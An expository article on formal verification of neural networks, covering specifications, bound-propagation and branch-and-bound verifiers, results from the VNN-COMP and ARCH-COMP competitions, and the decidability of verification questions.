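# Formal verification of neural networks, self-reference, and the limits of reading meaning from their internals

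## What a formal guarantee about a neural network states

Formal verification of neural networks uses mathematical proof to establish how a trained network behaves. A trained network is a fixed function. Its definition may contain millions of numbers, but it consists of a finite sequence of multiplications, additions and simple nonlinear steps, so people can prove theorems about it as they can about any other function. Programs called verifiers find many of these proofs automatically. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, trace the subject to networks that control autonomous systems such as aircraft. It later widened to include image classifiers, because even a very accurate classifier can change its answer when a picture is altered too slightly for people to see.

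Interpretability research tries to work out what the parts of a network compute, and knowing this may let a prover use fewer steps. Mathematical logic is also relevant because it limits what a system can prove about its own proofs. An ordinary theorem about a network involves no such self-reference, since the program doing the proving is separate from the network. Self-reference arises when a system has to trust its own proofs, or when someone asks a network to examine itself.

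### A network as a function

A feedforward network is a stack of layers. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) defines a layer as a matrix of weights A, a vector of biases b and an activation function f, which together turn an input vector x into f(Ax + b). Each layer's output is the next layer's input, so the network's function is the composition of its layers' functions. Each entry of a layer's output is called the activation of one neuron. The weights and biases are adjusted during training and stay constant afterwards.

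Much of the verification literature concerns one activation function, ReLU, defined by ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). It leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A neuron is active when its input z is positive and inactive when z is negative. Since ReLU has two linear pieces, a network built from it is piecewise linear, meaning that its input space divides into regions and the network computes a linear function within each one.

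Bollig's lecture notes contain a ReLU network small enough to check by hand:

N(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2) − ReLU(−x2)

The network has two inputs, three hidden neurons and one output. The hidden neurons have weights (1, −1), (0, 1) and (0, −1), the output adds the first two activations and subtracts the third, and all biases are zero. The network computes the larger of its two inputs. The second activation minus the third always equals x2, because it is x2 − 0 when x2 is positive and 0 − (−x2) when x2 is negative. The first activation is x1 − x2 when x1 is larger and zero otherwise, so adding it gives the larger input. On the input (3, −1), the three activations are 4, 0 and 1, and the output is 4 + 0 − 1 = 3.

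That argument is already a formal guarantee, and it covers every pair of real numbers. Bollig compares this network with another of the same shape, which has weights such as 0.33, −0.1 and 1.13. The second network comes close to the maximum on three test inputs, with outputs of 3.049 on (3, 2), 9.026 on (4, 9) and 92.79 on (4, 93). But at (−5, −5) none of its hidden neurons is active, so it returns only its output bias, 0.07, which is more than 5 above the correct answer.

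### Writing the rule down

A specification is a precise statement of which outputs are allowed for which inputs. The usual form pairs a precondition P on the input with a postcondition Q on the output, and the theorem to prove is

for all x: if P(x), then Q(N(x)).

An input that satisfies P while its output violates Q is a counterexample. For the maximum network, P might require both inputs to lie between 0 and 1, and Q might require the same of the output. The theorem is then true. Some rules, such as "the output is at least x1", relate the output to the input, so a postcondition on outputs alone can't express them. One workaround is to add connections that carry the input through to the output layer. The designers of one benchmark did this for an aircraft-taxiing controller, according to the latest report on the field's annual contest, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks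 Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

The contest's entrants read specifications in a common language, VNN-LIB, in which a specification describes a counterexample to the property being checked. If the verifier answers "unsatisfiable", no counterexample exists and the property holds. The language has been clumsy, and Cordeiro and colleagues give the example of a robustness rule for an image classifier that takes one line of mathematics but a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, have since given the language a formal grammar and semantics, and a query can now refer to several networks at once and to hidden layers.

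Most verification research concerns *local robustness*, the property that small changes to a given input leave the answer unchanged. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), an early and influential verifier paper, defines a classifier as δ-locally-robust at a point x if it assigns the same label to every x′ that differs from x by at most δ in each coordinate. If the output is a number, the postcondition limits how far it may move. For example, with δ = 0.1 around the input (3, 5), the maximum network's output stays between 4.9 and 5.1.

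A network is *monotone* if raising an input never lowers the output. The maximum network is monotone, but Bollig's untidy network isn't, because raising x1 from 0 to 4 while x2 stays at 9 lowers its output from 9.045 to 9.026. A violation that small would be easy to miss in testing, and whether it matters depends on how the network is used. Ladner and colleagues include monotonicity rules for networks that estimate the size of database query results and for a network that predicts the remaining life of aircraft components.

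Fitting such a rule into a verifier's format can change it slightly. *veriFIRE* (2026), a case study of an industrial wildfire detector, describes adding a linear layer in front of the detector for each pair of a background and a target, so that the combined network has a single input, an intensity scale s that starts at 1 and increases. The engineers compute the output at s = 1 beforehand and use the verifier to check a fixed bound over the whole range. This check can establish that no brighter target scores below the baseline, but the score could still rise and then fall partway back, which full monotonicity would rule out.

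The standard example of a *safety rule on a controller* comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Katz and colleagues studied a version made of 45 networks with 300 ReLU neurons each. Each network takes five measurements of an encounter and scores five possible advisories, and the lowest score is the best. Their Property 3 concerns an intruder that is straight ahead and closing. The precondition is that the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians of dead ahead and on a nearly opposite heading, while the aircraft is flying at 980 feet per second or more and the intruder at 960 or more. The postcondition is that "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score. Katz and colleagues proved this property for all 42 networks to which it applies.

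A claim about *average accuracy* might be that the network labels inputs drawn from a distribution D correctly with probability at least 0.9. No single input can refute that claim, and nobody can prove it without a mathematical description of D. The proof may be easy when D is simple. For example, if x1 and x2 are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the maximum network's average output is exactly 2/3. No such description exists for photographs, so researchers have only a sample to work with.

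### How far a guarantee reaches

A local robustness proof covers only the neighbourhood of one input, so it doesn't show that the network is robust around any other. The margin also varies from point to point. At one of the five points Katz and colleagues tried on an ACAS Xu network, robustness held for δ = 0.025 and failed for δ = 0.05. The controller rules are broader because each covers a whole region of possible encounters, but engineers still chose the regions.

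Guarantees for all inputs are harder to get. To state *global* robustness, Katz and colleagues place two copies of the network side by side and require that whenever their inputs are within δ of each other, their outputs are within ε. This doubles the number of neurons, and the search is no longer restricted to a small region. They were able to verify the property only on small networks. Control problems sometimes allow a guarantee for every state within set bounds, because their states have few dimensions. In one benchmark in the report by Ladner and colleagues, verifiers must prove that a safety certificate, itself a neural network, is valid at every state in a bounded space of two to six dimensions. The benchmark's networks have between 1,000 and 4,000 parameters.

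Some guarantees hold only with a stated probability. Two tools in the 2026 competition, NNV and n2v, offer a method called conformal prediction, which uses a sample of inputs to set bounds on the output. It works better on large networks but allows a stated rate of failure. That rate applies to inputs drawn from the same source as the sample, so it gives little assurance against an attacker who chooses the input.

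A published accuracy figure can mix these kinds of claim. Ladner and colleagues list a classifier of small photographs with 83.54% standard accuracy and 66.04% certified accuracy. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network labels correctly and for which a verifier proved that shifting every pixel by up to 2/255 of its range does not change the label. Each certificate is a theorem about one image's neighbourhood, while the percentages describe 10,000 test images. If those images are independent draws from the distribution of interest, Hoeffding's inequality puts the true standard accuracy within about 1.4 percentage points of the measured one, with 95% confidence. This is good evidence about the average case, but it is still an inference from a sample.

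### Proof, testing and the verifier's answer

Before anyone verified the ACAS Xu networks, the established way to certify such a system included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered that insufficient, because the inputs are continuous and a fault can lie between the simulated points. Testing can still disprove a claim about all inputs, because one failing input is enough and anyone can confirm it by running the network. Several verifiers therefore search for a counterexample first and attempt a proof only if they find none.

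How far a "proved" result can be trusted depends on the verifier. A verifier is *sound* if it never reports a false property as proved. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it always proves or disproves the property. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound. Many fast verifiers are sound but incomplete because they compute a range that is certain to contain every possible output but may be wider than necessary. Suppose a verifier computes that the maximum network's output lies between 0 and 2 when both inputs lie between 0 and 1. This range proves that the output is at most 2. The output is also never more than 1, but the range is too wide to prove it, so the verifier has to return what *FAME* (2026) calls a "don't know".

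A complete procedure is guaranteed to reach an answer given enough time, but that may be more time than is available. Katz and colleagues proved that their procedure is sound and complete in exact arithmetic, yet their program ran out of time on one of their ten ACAS Xu properties and, for another property, on four of the 45 networks.

Unsoundness is worse than incompleteness because a false "proved" can lead people to rely on a property the network lacks. The competition's scoring reflects this by giving 10 points for a correct answer, 0 for "unknown" and −150 for a wrong answer. One entrant, SobolBox, reports some properties as holding after only testing a sample of outputs. Its developer describes those verdicts as high-confidence but unsound.

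### The specification gap

Local robustness can be stated in one line, but nobody has yet written a formal definition of "this picture shows a dog". Bollig observes that an animal classifier is correct when it labels dogs as dogs and cats as cats, but proving this requires a mathematical condition on pixel values for being a picture of a dog, and anyone who had such a condition would probably not need the network. The difference between what people want from a network and what they can write down is the *specification gap*. A proof covers only what was written down, so a classifier that labels every image "cat" can be proved perfectly robust even though it mislabels every dog.

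The gap affects preconditions too. A network should behave well on the inputs it will receive in use, but Cordeiro and colleagues point out that in most cases no precise definition of that set exists. The common substitute is a collection of small regions around the training examples, and an ordinary new photograph can fall outside all of them.

This problem is worse for text. For a benchmark on filtering questions to medical chatbots, researchers turned sentences into vectors of 30 numbers, generated rewordings of each sentence, and drew the smallest box containing the resulting vectors. The verifier must prove that the network gives every point in the box the right label. But the box may contain points that correspond to no sentence, and a rewording the researchers didn't generate may fall outside it.

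Some researchers have tried to fill the gap by adding components. *Generate and Verify* (2020) puts a decoder, a function that turns a physical configuration into an image, in front of a vision network so that the specification can mention the configuration. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) trains a second network to recognise stop signs and uses its output in the specification. Both make it possible to state new theorems, but these are about the images the decoder produces, or whatever the second network classifies as a stop sign. Whether they hold for real scenes and real stop signs depends on a component that nobody has verified.

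A written rule can also be stricter than intended. Under Property 2 for ACAS Xu, "clear of conflict" must never be the worst-scored advisory when the intruder is distant and much slower. Verification found real counterexamples in 35 networks. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, even when the other aircraft is far away, and the researchers report that this was later judged acceptable.

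### Features and circuits

Another response to the gap is to look inside the network for the concept that nobody can write down. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022) proposes specifications based on patterns of neuron activation instead of regions around data points. Interpretability researchers use the word *feature* for a direction or pattern in a network's activations that they take to represent some property of the input. They use *circuit* for a subset of the network's components and connections that they think produces a given behaviour.

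The maximum network contains a simple example of both. Its first hidden neuron is active exactly when x1 exceeds x2, so its activity can serve as a feature for "the first number is larger". The other two hidden neurons, with their connections to the output, form a circuit that passes on x2 unchanged. An interpretation of the whole network, meaning a description in terms people understand, is then "take x2 and add the amount by which x1 exceeds it, if any". A line of algebra confirms this interpretation because the network has only three hidden neurons. In a network with millions of neurons, researchers mostly infer features and circuits from experiments, and more than one circuit may explain the same behaviour.

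## How verifiers bound a network's outputs and split the remaining cases

One line of algebra proves what the maximum network computes, because a person can see how its three hidden neurons work together. Verifiers usually work without such insight. They start from the set of allowed inputs, compute a range that is certain to contain every output, and compare that range with the specification. If the range is too wide to show whether the specification holds, they divide the problem into smaller cases and compute a range for each.

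The maximum network, ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2) − ReLU(−x2), is small enough to illustrate each method. Suppose both inputs lie between 0 and 1. The output then never exceeds 1, and the task is to prove the weaker claim that it never exceeds 1.2.

### Interval bounds

The method that takes the least computation works layer by layer, computing an interval that contains each neuron's value. Here x1 − x2 lies between −1 and 1, x2 between 0 and 1, and −x2 between −1 and 0. The three activations therefore lie in [0, 1], [0, 1] and [0, 0]. The output is the sum of the first two minus the third, so it lies in [0, 2].

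This range is sound, but its upper end is twice the true maximum. An output of 2 would require x2 to be 0 in the first neuron and 1 in the second. Interval arithmetic can't rule this out because it keeps a separate range for each neuron and doesn't record that both depend on the same x2.

The error grows with depth. Suppose a second copy of the network takes the first copy's output and a third input x3, also between 0 and 1, so that together they compute the largest of three numbers. The interval bound rises to 3. Each further copy adds 1 to the bound, while the true maximum stays at 1. But intervals are fast to compute, taking about as much computation as running the network twice.

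### Linear relaxation

A relaxation is a simpler set or function that contains every behaviour of the original. Suppose a neuron's input z lies between l and u, where l is negative and u is positive. Researchers call such a neuron *unstable*, because its input can have either sign. Two straight lines then enclose its ReLU:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α between 0 and 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of ReLU's graph over the interval, and the lower line passes through the origin and lies on or below the graph. A neuron whose input can't change sign is *stable* and needs no relaxation, because its ReLU equals either z or 0 over the whole interval.

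Only the first neuron of the maximum network is unstable on this square of inputs. With l = −1 and u = 1, its activation is at most (x1 − x2 + 1)/2. The second neuron contributes exactly x2 and the third contributes 0, so

N(x1, x2) ≤ (x1 − x2 + 1)/2 + x2 = (x1 + x2 + 1)/2 ≤ 1.5.

This is tighter than 2 because the bound remains a formula in x1 and x2 until the last step, which lets part of x2 cancel. For the largest of three numbers, the same method gives a bound of 1.9, while intervals give 3.

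CROWN, the method behind a family of verifiers, automates this calculation. It starts from the output and substitutes backwards, layer by layer, until only the inputs remain. At each unstable neuron it uses the upper or the lower line, depending on the sign of that neuron's coefficient. To draw the lines, CROWN needs l and u for every hidden neuron. It can find these with further backward passes, but the extra passes make it slower than interval propagation.

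The slope α can be any value from 0 to 1, and the best choice depends on the claim. To prove that the output is at least x1, α = 1 works, because the lower line gives N ≥ (x1 − x2) + x2 = x1. With α = 0 the bound is only N ≥ x2, which doesn't prove the claim. A variant called α-CROWN adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent, according to the developers' description in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). Every slope in the range gives a valid bound, so the program can stop the search at any point.

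### Zonotopes and star sets

Some verifiers instead push a set of points, such as a zonotope, forward through the layers. A *zonotope* is described by a centre plus a weighted sum of noise terms e1, e2, ..., each of which varies between −1 and 1. The two inputs are x1 = 0.5 + 0.5e1 and x2 = 0.5 + 0.5e2. The terms keep their names through addition and subtraction, so the verifier can track which quantities depend on the same input. For example, x1 − x2 becomes 0.5e1 − 0.5e2.

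An unstable ReLU adds a new noise term to cover the uncertainty. Here the first activation becomes 0.5(x1 − x2) + 0.25 + 0.25e3, and the output becomes

0.75 + 0.25e1 + 0.25e2 + 0.25e3,

which lies between 0 and 1.5. The upper bound is the same as CROWN's. But this zonotope encloses ReLU between two parallel lines, so the lower slope is stuck at 0.5. It therefore can't prove that the output is at least x1, since it allows the difference to fall to −0.5. Two tools in the annual verification competition, CORA and PyRAT, use zonotopes.

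A *star set* also has a centre and a list of directions, but linear inequalities restrict how far a point may move along them. If a is the first neuron's activation, a star set can include the constraints a ≥ 0, a ≥ x1 − x2 and a ≤ (x1 − x2 + 1)/2. These form a triangle around ReLU's graph, the tightest convex shape that contains it over the interval. Finding the largest output then means solving a linear program, an optimisation problem whose objective and constraints are linear. The largest output is again 1.5, but the constraints also imply that the output is at least x1.

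Star sets can be exact too, if the verifier splits a set in two at every unstable neuron, but the number of sets may then grow very quickly. NNV, a star-set tool from Vanderbilt University, therefore leaves the exact method until last. According to its developers, it first runs simulations to look for a counterexample, then tries loose approximations, then tighter ones.

### Branch and bound

None of these calculations proves that the maximum network's output is at most 1.2. At x1 = x2 = 1, the first activation is actually 0, but the triangle allows it to be 0.5, which would make the output 1.5. This relaxation of the whole square therefore cannot prove the bound on its own.

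Branch and bound deals with this by splitting the problem into cases and bounding each one, until it has proved them all or one fails. The natural split is on the sign of x1 − x2:

- If x1 ≥ x2, the first activation is exactly x1 − x2, so the output is x1, which is at most 1.
- If x1 ≤ x2, the first activation is 0, so the output is x2, which is at most 1.

The unstable neuron is now stable in each case, so nothing remains to relax and the verifier obtains the true maximum. In a larger network, a case may still have many unstable neurons after one split. The verifier then splits that case again, which produces a tree of cases.

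A verifier should also use the condition that defines each case. Suppose the claim is that the output is at least x2. When x1 ≥ x2, the output is x1, so the verifier must show that x1 − x2 is never negative. The input ranges alone allow it to be as low as −1. β-CROWN, an extension of CROWN, subtracts β times a quantity that is nonnegative in that case and searches for the β that gives the best bound. Here that quantity is x1 − x2 itself, so setting β = 1 reduces the expression to 0, which proves the claim.

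A verifier can also split the inputs. Cutting the square into boxes shrinks the range of x1 − x2 in each, and four boxes are enough to prove a bound of 1.2. However, input splitting can never prove the exact bound of 1 in this example. The box containing the corner (1, 1), with sides s1 and s2, always gets a bound of 1 + s1s2/(s1 + s2), which exceeds 1 however small the box is. Input splitting suits networks with few inputs. PyRAT's developers use it on smaller problems and split on neurons in larger ReLU networks.

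Verifiers can also avoid some splits, for example by discarding inputs that can't be counterexamples. Since the output is at most (x1 + x2 + 1)/2, an output above 1.2 would need x1 + x2 > 1.4, so both inputs would have to exceed 0.4. Recomputing the relaxation on that smaller box raises this threshold to 0.8, and on the remaining box the output is at most 1.1. This proves the bound of 1.2 without a split. CORA narrows the set of possible counterexamples in a similar way, and the α,β-CROWN team added a related technique in 2025. The team reports that this technique cut both problem size and running time by more than half on one family of control problems.

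A *cutting plane* is an extra inequality that is true of the network but missing from the relaxation. In the maximum network, the first activation is at most 1 − x2, because x1 is at most 1. Adding x2 to both sides shows that the output is at most 1. Some versions of CROWN search for such inequalities automatically.

### ReLUs as logical cases

Another group of verifiers comes from research on satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether any assignment of values makes a set of conditions true. These programs search directly for a counterexample, which for the maximum network would be inputs between 0 and 1 that make the output greater than 1.2.

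Reluplex, the 2017 verifier by Katz and colleagues, represents each ReLU by two variables, its input z and its output a. It first applies the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, without requiring that a = max(z, 0). This might produce x1 = x2 = 1, z = 0 and a = 0.5, with a network output of 1.5. These values violate the ReLU rule, so Reluplex changes a or z to satisfy it, then uses simplex to fix any linear constraint that the change violated.

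If the same pair needs repair repeatedly, Reluplex splits it into two cases, "z ≥ 0 and a = z" and "z ≤ 0 and a = 0". For the maximum network, the first case requires x1 to exceed 1.2 and the second requires x2 to exceed 1.2. Both are impossible, so no counterexample exists. Branch and bound examined the same two cases, but Reluplex splits a neuron only after repairs have failed, so it may leave many neurons unsplit. Its successor, Marabou, also splits cases, adds stronger methods for tightening bounds, and can distribute the cases among several processors.

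NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, gives each ReLU a true-or-false variable that records whether the neuron is active. It sets some of these variables, then computes bounds to check whether a counterexample is still possible. If not, it identifies which settings caused the conflict and records a rule against repeating that combination. For example, it may find that no counterexample has neuron 3 active and neuron 7 inactive. The rule then eliminates every other branch with that combination, whereas ordinary branch and bound would have to rule it out again each time it came up.

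For small networks, α,β-CROWN can instead pass the problem to a general solver for mixed-integer programs, which are linear programs in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each unstable ReLU has its own variable, which must be 0 or 1 and represents the ReLU's state.

### Unstable neurons and the cost of a proof

A network with k unstable neurons can have up to 2^k cases. Most of these are usually impossible or easy to rule out in groups, but Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential growth on every network.

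The number of unstable neurons depends on the range of inputs being checked as well as the network. In the earlier robustness example, where both inputs may move by 0.1 around (3, 5), x1 − x2 stays between −2.2 and −1.8, so every neuron in the maximum network is stable. The network then returns x2, and interval bounds alone give the exact answer. They were not enough for the same network when both inputs ranged from 0 to 1.

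Two networks that compute the same function can also differ in difficulty. In the maximum network, ReLU(x2) − ReLU(−x2) equals x2. So does

0.5 + ReLU(x2 − 0.5) − ReLU(0.5 − x2),

but both of its neurons change sign in the middle of the input range. With this replacement, splitting on x1 − x2 leaves a bound of 1.25 in the case where x1 ≥ x2. Proving 1.2 now takes a second split, although the network's behaviour hasn't changed anywhere.

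A program called Relusplitter alters existing test problems by destabilising stable neurons while keeping the network's function the same. The 2026 competition report by Ladner and colleagues includes results on 120 problems, a mixture of originals and altered versions. α,β-CROWN proved all 96 true properties. SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entrant that uses CROWN and α-CROWN bounds but never splits, proved 28 of them.

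SuperSimple's other results also suggest how much splitting contributes. It proved 54 of the 139 true properties of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, while the leading tools proved them all. On a set of malware classifiers it proved 120 of 121, so splitting was hardly necessary there. It proved nothing on one set of photograph classifiers, but that set excluded images that plain CROWN could verify.

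### Training networks to be easier to verify

How hard a network is to verify depends on its weights, so developers can train it to be easier to verify. *Interval bound training* computes output intervals for a small box around each training example. It then penalises the network for the error in the worst case these intervals allow, where the correct label's score is at the bottom of its range and every other score is at the top. This favours weights that keep the intervals narrow, which tends to leave fewer neurons unstable.

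*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares two controllers for a simulated robot that has to avoid an obstacle and reach a goal. ARCH-COMP is an annual friendly competition on verifying control systems. The controllers are the same size, with two hidden layers of 64 neurons each. One was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and the other with sets of states in place of single points. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the ordinary controller and about 2 seconds to verify the one trained on sets. CROWN-Reach, a version of α,β-CROWN for control systems, had to divide the starting positions into 640 boxes for the ordinary controller and 25 for the one trained on sets. A third tool, JuliaReach, could verify only the controller trained on sets.

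This training usually lowers accuracy, because weights that keep the bounds narrow may not be the ones that classify best. Ladner and colleagues list six image classifiers trained with a method that combines interval bounds with examples from a simulated attack. Two of them share a basic design and classify the same small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection. The classifier described earlier, trained for shifts of 2/255, has 83.54% standard accuracy, and the one trained for shifts of 8/255 has 57.19%. Ordinary convolutional networks commonly exceed 90% on CIFAR-10. However, α,β-CROWN ran out of time less often on the second classifier (1.34% of test images, compared with 6.58% for the first), even though the perturbations were four times as large.

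Larger networks recover some accuracy but make verification harder. A wider version of the first classifier reaches 85.37% standard accuracy, while its certified accuracy falls from 66.04% to 60.28%. The wider network may not be less robust, because the verifier reached its limit of 1,000 seconds on 14.33% of the test images. If it had proved all of those images robust, the wider network would have the higher certified accuracy.

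### The annual verification competition

The best broad comparison of verifiers is VNN-COMP, held every year since 2020. Its organisers run every tool on cloud computers of equal cost. Each problem consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. Related problems form a benchmark, whose time limits normally total at most six hours. The organisers score answers as described earlier, then scale the results so that the best tool on each benchmark receives 100, which gives a benchmark with 12 problems the same weight as one with 1,080.

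Eight teams submitted tools in 2025 and one withdrew during the evaluation. The regular track had 16 benchmarks, each with votes from at least half of the participants, so the highest possible score was 1,600. Kaulen and colleagues report these scores:

- α,β-CROWN: 1566.9
- NeuralSAT: 1430.2
- PyRAT: 1228.4
- CORA: 987.2
- NNV: 796.4
- nnenum: 740.3
- SobolBox: 593.3

A second ranking, which tolerates small rounding differences, has the same top four.

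All 16 benchmarks returned in 2026, some in revised form. The table lists the size of their networks, the number of inputs that can vary, and the share of problems that α,β-CROWN solved in 2026 by finding either a proof or a counterexample.

| Benchmark | What the networks do | Parameters | Varying inputs | Solved in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Aircraft collision advisories | 13,000 | 5 | 100% |
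| cersyve | Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 100% |
| cGAN | Generate road images | 500,000–68 million | 5 | 95.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Classify photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 80.0% |
| Collins RUL | Predict the life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 100% |
| CORA | Classify digits and photographs | 575,000–1.1 million | 784–3,072 | 84.4% |
| Dist Shift | Classify distorted digits | 342,000–855,000 | 792 | 100% |
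| LinearizeNN | Steer a taxiing aircraft | 203,000 | 4 | 100% |
| MalBeWare | Classify malware | 102,000–1.5 million | 4,000 | 100% |
| MetaRoom | Recognise objects as a camera moves | 466,000–7.4 million | 5,376 | 99.0% |
| NN4Sys | Database and video-streaming tasks | 33,000–37 million | 1–308 | 100% |
| safeNLP | Filter questions to chatbots | 4,000 | 30 | 100% |
| SAT ReLU | Encode logical formulas | 100–35,000 | 2–100 | 100% |
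| SoundnessBench | Test verifiers with hidden counterexamples | 1.7 million | 12,000 | 98.3% |
| TinyImageNet | Classify photographs | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 88.5% |
| TLL Verify Bench | Synthetic lattice functions | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 100% |

A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The largest network in either year was VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties in 2026. Some of those properties allow only one pixel to change, but others allow changes to all 150,528 input values. The lattice networks have up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, and five tools solved every problem on them. The CIFAR-100 classifiers are much smaller, yet a fifth of their problems remained unsolved, partly because the designers had filtered out easy cases.

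At the other extreme, one benchmark on the stability of a drone controller uses a network listed at 275 parameters. Only α,β-CROWN and one other tool proved any of the benchmark's 68 true properties. The verifier has to cover a region of a six-dimensional state space rather than a small neighbourhood of one input. A large region makes more neurons unstable, and the error from relaxing them grows through the layers.

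Thirteen tools took part in the July 2026 competition, which had 24 regular benchmarks and a maximum score of 2,400. α,β-CROWN won again with 2,344.0 and solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems. Vibecheck came second with 2,278.6, ahead of PyRAT with 1,813.6 and NeuralSAT with 1,725.5. Penalties for wrong verdicts reduced NeuralSAT's score to zero on two benchmarks. Vibecheck was new that year, and researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. It combines most of the methods above, including interval-style bounds, zonotopes, star sets, adjustable slopes and branch and bound.

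Verification of the ACAS Xu problems has become much faster. When Katz and colleagues introduced them, verification took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds each.

These scores probably overstate what an ordinary user would achieve, since most teams tune their tools to the benchmarks. NeuralSAT's developers say their tool needs no such tuning. König, Bosman and colleagues (2024), in *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*, tested verifiers on 79 networks and found that no single algorithm was best on every problem. They suggest running a portfolio of verifiers, because one often succeeds where another fails. They also found that most of the algorithms supported only ReLU networks.

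### Controllers in a feedback loop

The ACAS Xu properties concern one advisory at a time. They do not establish whether an aircraft that follows the advisories will avoid a collision, because each advisory changes the aircraft's course and therefore the network's next input. Establishing that requires verifying the network together with a mathematical model of the plant, the engineering term for the system it controls.

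The verifier starts with a set of possible initial states. It bounds the commands the controller could issue from that set, then bounds every state the plant could reach before the controller takes its next reading. The next round starts from this new set. Small overestimates carry over between rounds and can grow until the result is useless. To limit this growth, CROWN-Reach combines linear bounds on the network with Taylor models, which describe the plant's motion by a polynomial plus an error interval.

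In one ARCH-COMP problem, a car's cruise controller has to keep a safe distance for five seconds after the car in front brakes. The controller takes a reading every 0.1 seconds, so the verifier must go through 50 rounds. All four tools in the 2026 competition proved this property, each in less than four seconds.

VerticalCAS, a related collision-avoidance system, advises pilots to climb or descend. In the verification problem, the aircraft must stay more than 100 feet above or below an intruder over ten one-second steps. For a pilot who always chooses the middle of the accelerations that the advisory permits, CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved safety at initial descent rates of 19.5 and 22.5 feet per second and found violations at 25.5 and 28.5. CORA and CROWN-Reach also analyzed a pilot who always picks the acceleration that brings the aircraft closer to the intruder, and only the 19.5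 rate was safe. These results cover two fixed rules for choosing an acceleration, but the full specification requires safety for every permitted choice.

A verdict on a feedback loop also depends on how the model represents time. The controllers in these problems take readings at intervals and hold each command until the next reading. A tool called immrax models the controller as responding continuously. It found a violation in a pendulum problem that the other three tools had proved safe, but the results don't conflict because they concern different systems.

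The controllers in ARCH-COMP are small, with at most about a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. The results were almost the same as in 2025. Longer sequences and more complicated plants are still difficult. For a drone with 12 state variables, CORA finished in 33 seconds, while CROWN-Reach needed almost an hour and 1,024 subdivisions. JuliaReach succeeded only after shrinking the range of each initial position and velocity by a factor of 100. A controller that balances a pole on a cart takes a reading every 0.02 seconds, or 500 times in ten seconds. CORA was the only tool to verify it, and only for starting ranges 40% as wide as the specification required.

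No tool solved the spacecraft-docking problem as posed, in which the speed limit depends on the distance to the other craft. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to this nonlinear limit, since the plant and controller are both fairly simple. The simulated flights looked stable, but CORA's bounds on the possible positions kept expanding over the 40 seconds. JuliaReach completed a proof only with the range of initial velocities halved.

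## Which questions about networks can be decided, and at what cost

A verifier may run out of time because it is inefficient or because the problem is hard. A problem is *decidable* if some algorithm answers every instance of it correctly in a finite number of steps, however large. Whether verification is decidable, and how quickly the required computation grows, depends on the activation function, the length of the inputs and the precision of the arithmetic.

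### Linear properties of ReLU networks

Linear real arithmetic is a language for statements about real numbers. Its formulas can add variables, multiply them by fixed rational numbers and compare the results, but they can't multiply one variable by another. They can combine comparisons with "and", "or" and "not", and begin with "for all" or "there exists".

Bollig translates ReLU networks into this language one neuron at a time. A linear equation sets the neuron's input z to its weighted sum plus bias, and a second formula joins the two cases that Reluplex splits on:

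(z ≤ 0 and a = 0) or (z > 0 and a = z).

A counterexample to the earlier claim that the maximum network's output never exceeds 1.2 is a set of values that satisfies z = x1 − x2, the formula above, the two input ranges and a + x2 > 1.2.

Questions of this kind are decidable because an algorithm can try every combination of active and inactive neurons. Each combination leaves only linear inequalities, and linear programming can determine whether they have a solution. Branch and bound can avoid trying most combinations.

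Some specifications mix "for all" with "there exists". For example, "the network can produce every output" means that for every y there exists an x with N(x) = y. Bollig decides such statements with automata, machines with finitely many states that read a string one symbol at a time. He writes real numbers as infinite strings of binary digits and builds an automaton that reads the digits of all the variables in parallel and accepts exactly the values that satisfy the formula. One automaton checks addition by tracking the carry. Merging two automata expresses "or", exchanging accepted and rejected strings expresses "not", and erasing one variable's row of digits expresses "there exists". The statement is true if the final automaton accepts at least one string. These automata can be enormous. The known upper limit on their size is doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

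Linear real arithmetic can express robustness, monotonicity, the ACAS Xu rules and the equivalence of two networks. A specification can also include products of variables, because Alfred Tarski proved that real arithmetic with multiplication is decidable too.

### Why the problem is NP-complete

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps stays below some fixed power of the input size. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that such algorithms solve. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" answer has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. An NP-complete problem is in NP and at least as hard as every other problem there, so a polynomial-time algorithm for one would give a polynomial-time algorithm for every problem in NP.

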